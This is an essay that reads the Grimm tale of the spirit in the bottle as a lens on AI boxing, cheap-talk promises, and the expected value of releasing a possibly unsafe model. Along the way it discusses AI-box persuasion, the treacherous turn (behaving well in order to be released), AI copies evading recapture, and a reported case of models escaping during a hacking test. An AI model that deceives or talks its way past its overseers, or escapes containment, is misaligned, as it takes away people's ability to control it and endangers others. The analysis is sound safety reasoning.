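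In this scene, the roles fit better when reversed. The student can't fight the spirit and has nothing to offer it, so he can only talk. He gets what he wants by working out what the spirit would like him to believe about it. A boxed AI is in much the same position with its gatekeeper, as Yudkowsky was when he played the AI in his experiments. The spirit, like a gatekeeper, has all the physical power and feels sure that it is in control until the cork goes back in. The student's cleverness is therefore little reassurance about boxing, because the AI may be the clever one.

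### The promise

Back in the bottle, the spirit promises not to harm the student and to reward him richly. The spirit gives up nothing by promising, nobody can check the promise, and nothing binds the spirit to keep it. Economists call such messages "cheap talk." *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when a listener can learn something from them.

In one of their examples, a company has a demanding job and an easy one, and wants to know whether an applicant named Sally has high or low ability. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she will tell the truth and the company can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way and the company will learn nothing from her claim.

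The spirit is like the second Sally. Suppose the student thinks, before the spirit speaks, that there is a 30% chance it means well. A friendly spirit would promise not to hurt him, but so would a murderous one, so the promise shouldn't change his estimate. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from the notes for an MIT course, gives the general rule that no message is informative in equilibrium when the speaker always wants the listener to choose the same one of two actions.

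Bostrom made the same point about AI. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021) quotes a 2014 passage in which Bostrom considers letting an AI out only after it has behaved well in its box. He objects that good behavior in the box serves "friendly and unfriendly AIs alike," because both want to get out. His argument covers conduct as well as speech, so it goes further than the tale does. The spirit in the tale does not behave well for long. As soon as it is free, it tells the student that it will kill him, which gives him time to think of a trick, and a more careful enemy would not have warned him.

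Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement about what someone intends to do. The speaker should want the listener to believe it only if it is true, and once the listener believes it, the speaker should have a reason to carry it out. If two friends want to eat together and one tells the other which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests. The spirit's promise fails the first test because the spirit wants the student to believe it even if it plans to break his neck, and fails the second because the spirit has no obvious reason to pay him once he has pulled the cork.

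Some of what a captive says can still be informative. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who always wants to make a sale. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent, but can credibly say which is better, because he gains equally from selling either. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and leaves the buyer better off too. Similarly, the spirit could perhaps have told the student truthfully whether a healing cloth or a bag of silver would suit him better. A gatekeeper may also get honest answers from an AI that wants to get out, as long as the answers don't affect its chances of release. That excludes the question of whether the AI is safe to release, because the answer does affect those chances.

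Farrell and Rabin also remark that people lie less than game theory suggests. That might give the student some reason to believe the spirit's promise, but the promise contradicts the spirit's own rule that it must break the neck of whoever frees it.

The jinni in the *Nights* swore by a God it had reason to fear, but AI agents may have less at stake when they make a promise. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats their promises as talk that doesn't bind them, partly because people can start and stop agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. Human societies often solve this problem with an outside authority that enforces agreements, but the student, alone in a forest, has no such authority to turn to.

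### The second release

The student gives himself two reasons for opening the bottle again. The spirit may keep its word, and even if it doesn't, "he will not get the better of me." These can be written as two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the spirit keeps its promise, and let *r* be the chance that, if it breaks the promise, the student gets it back into the bottle before it hurts him. Let *G* be what he gains from the reward and *L* what he loses if the spirit kills him. If leaving the cork in is worth nothing either way, and so is a successful recapture, release pays when

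*pG* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L*.

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. He loses only if the spirit breaks its word and he fails to recapture it.

Suppose he is 90% sure the spirit will keep its promise and values his life at a hundred times the reward, so that *p* = 0.9, *G* = 1 and *L* = 100. With no chance of recapture, release is worth 0.9 − 10, or −9.1. It is a very bad bet, even though it will probably turn out well. The table shows how the value of release changes with *r*.

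| Chance of recapture (*r*) | Value of release if *p* = 0.9 | *p* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | −4.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

The student says only that the spirit will "perhaps" keep its word, which sounds closer to 0.5 than to 0.9. On these numbers he would have to be 99% sure of recapturing it. His case therefore depends almost entirely on his second reason, and his evidence for that is one success against a spirit that had never seen the trick. Now that the spirit has seen it, it would be foolish to climb into the bottle again, and it could break his neck without stopping to talk first. He should have lowered his estimate of *r* after the recapture, but he seems to have raised it.

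The numbers are only illustrative, and different ones could justify the student's choice. He is poor, his education has stopped, and the spirit has offered him enough to live on for the rest of his life. If he values that at 12 instead of 1, release is worth the risk at *p* = 0.9 even with no chance of recapture, because the expected gain of 10.8 exceeds the expected loss of 10. People often accept some risk of death for money. But the student considers only the risk to his own life. A gatekeeper who releases a dangerous AI also risks the lives of people who never agreed to it, and *L* could be enormous. If it were 10,000, with *G* = 1 and no recapture, she would need to be about 99.99% sure that the AI was safe. *G* may also be smaller than it looks. A boxed AI can already answer questions, so release adds only what it could not do by talking.

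The formula treats *p* and *r* as separate, but a captive that expects to be caught has a reason to behave. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers an AI that cares nothing for people and can either buy or steal zinc that they own. If people would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it, they will punish it, and the AI does better to trade. It steals only when the threat of punishment is not credible. A spirit that feared the bottle might likewise keep its word out of self-interest, which would make the student's confidence more reasonable than it looks. But the argument assumes an AI too weak to evade punishment. With a stronger AI, *r* is close to zero, so fear of recapture does not change *p*.

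The student also gives up his bargaining position when he pulls the cork, because the spirit then needs nothing more from him. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a similar change, in which exchange can keep people above their baseline only while the AI's independence from them stays below a certain level. If the AI doesn't care about people and has strong bargaining power, they fall below the baseline even when the AI depends on them completely. On this view, the student was lucky that the spirit cared about its promise, or at least had no objection to keeping it.

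### How an AI differs from the spirit

Unlike the student, who finds a finished spirit and cannot change its character, developers build and train an AI, so they can try to raise *p* long before anyone considers releasing it. Training also gives an AI knowledge that the spirit lacked. A large language model's training data almost certainly included the Grimms' tales and a great deal of writing about AIs that deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that such writing can be self-fulfilling, for good or ill. Some of its test questions turn passages from articles about AI into choices. In one, an AI that controls content recommendations can quietly shift public opinion in favor of AI or leave the matter to democratic processes.

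The bottle is also a better container than real ones. The spirit gets out only when someone opens the bottle, but *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the models in OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test got out on their own.

Another difference is that people can copy an AI. The student has to get only one spirit into one bottle. If ten copies of an AI were loose and a gatekeeper had an independent 91% chance of catching each, the chance of catching all ten would be only 39%. The copies might not be independent, since a trick that fooled one could fool the rest. A gatekeeper also might not learn much about one copy from another's promise. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical case with two copies of Anthropic's Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told that the flight should go to Copenhagen. It is hard to say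 whether they would cooperate or compete.

In KHM 99 the student alone decides whether to open the bottle, but several companies make that decision about AI, and they don't always agree. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because of possible hacking risks, while Anthropic said that its own most capable models did not require a pause if it followed its safeguards. Competition can also weaken the effect of one company's refusal. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic, and that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours later. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who resigned from Anthropic as saying that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.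 If each company makes the student's calculation for itself, the most optimistic one opens its bottle first, and the others' caution may make little difference.

Companies also release models deliberately, as products. Schneier and Raghavan, whose main concern is literal wishes, write that powerful genies "have now been put in everyone's hands." Such a release can happen in stages, which a cork does not allow. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September 2026 it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Even an unreleased model may already be in use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but used heavily for coding and other internal tasks, and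 it would be odd to call that model bottled.

By November 2026 some of the people closest to these models wanted to keep the cork in. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

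Anthropic's reply is a good objection to using the tale as a guide to this dispute. The spirit is harmless while the cork is in, so the student's only real decision is whether to pull it. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it on the company's own code has already taken some of the risk. The employees who want to stop training are worried about a decision that has no counterpart in KHM 99, where the spirit already exists when the story begins.

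### Whether a story can be evidence

A more general reason to distrust all of this is that the tale is fiction. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complains that people who hear about advanced AI immediately bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They don't believe the films, but they treat them like historical cases from another planet. He admits that he once defended a point about intelligence by arguing that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was treating a fictional event as if it had happened.

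One of his objections applies especially well to KHM 99. A story follows a single line of events and can't give probabilities. He illustrates this with a scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. The Grimms tell only the version in which the spirit keeps its word. If the chance of that was 90%, they have left out the one student in ten who died under the oak, and that risk makes opening the bottle a bad bet. Storytellers also have little use for a student who leaves the cork in, because little would happen to him. Even a large collection of bottle stories therefore wouldn't show how often it is wise to open the bottle.

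Yudkowsky also objects that a story draws readers' attention to the questions it raises. Someone who starts with *The Matrix* will ask who would win a war between people and machines, and may never ask what other kinds of mind an AI could have. KHM 99 similarly makes release look like one decision by one person and suggests that the captive's character is fixed.

These are good reasons not to predict anything from the tale, but it can still expose an assumption, as a made-up example can show a gap in an argument. The student assumes that he can beat the spirit again because he has beaten it once. Someone who says that a company can always shut down a model if it misbehaves is also assuming a high value of *r*, perhaps without having thought about it. They may be right, and the tale isn't evidence either way. But they should be able to say how they arrived at their estimate, and whether it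 came from tests on a weaker model.
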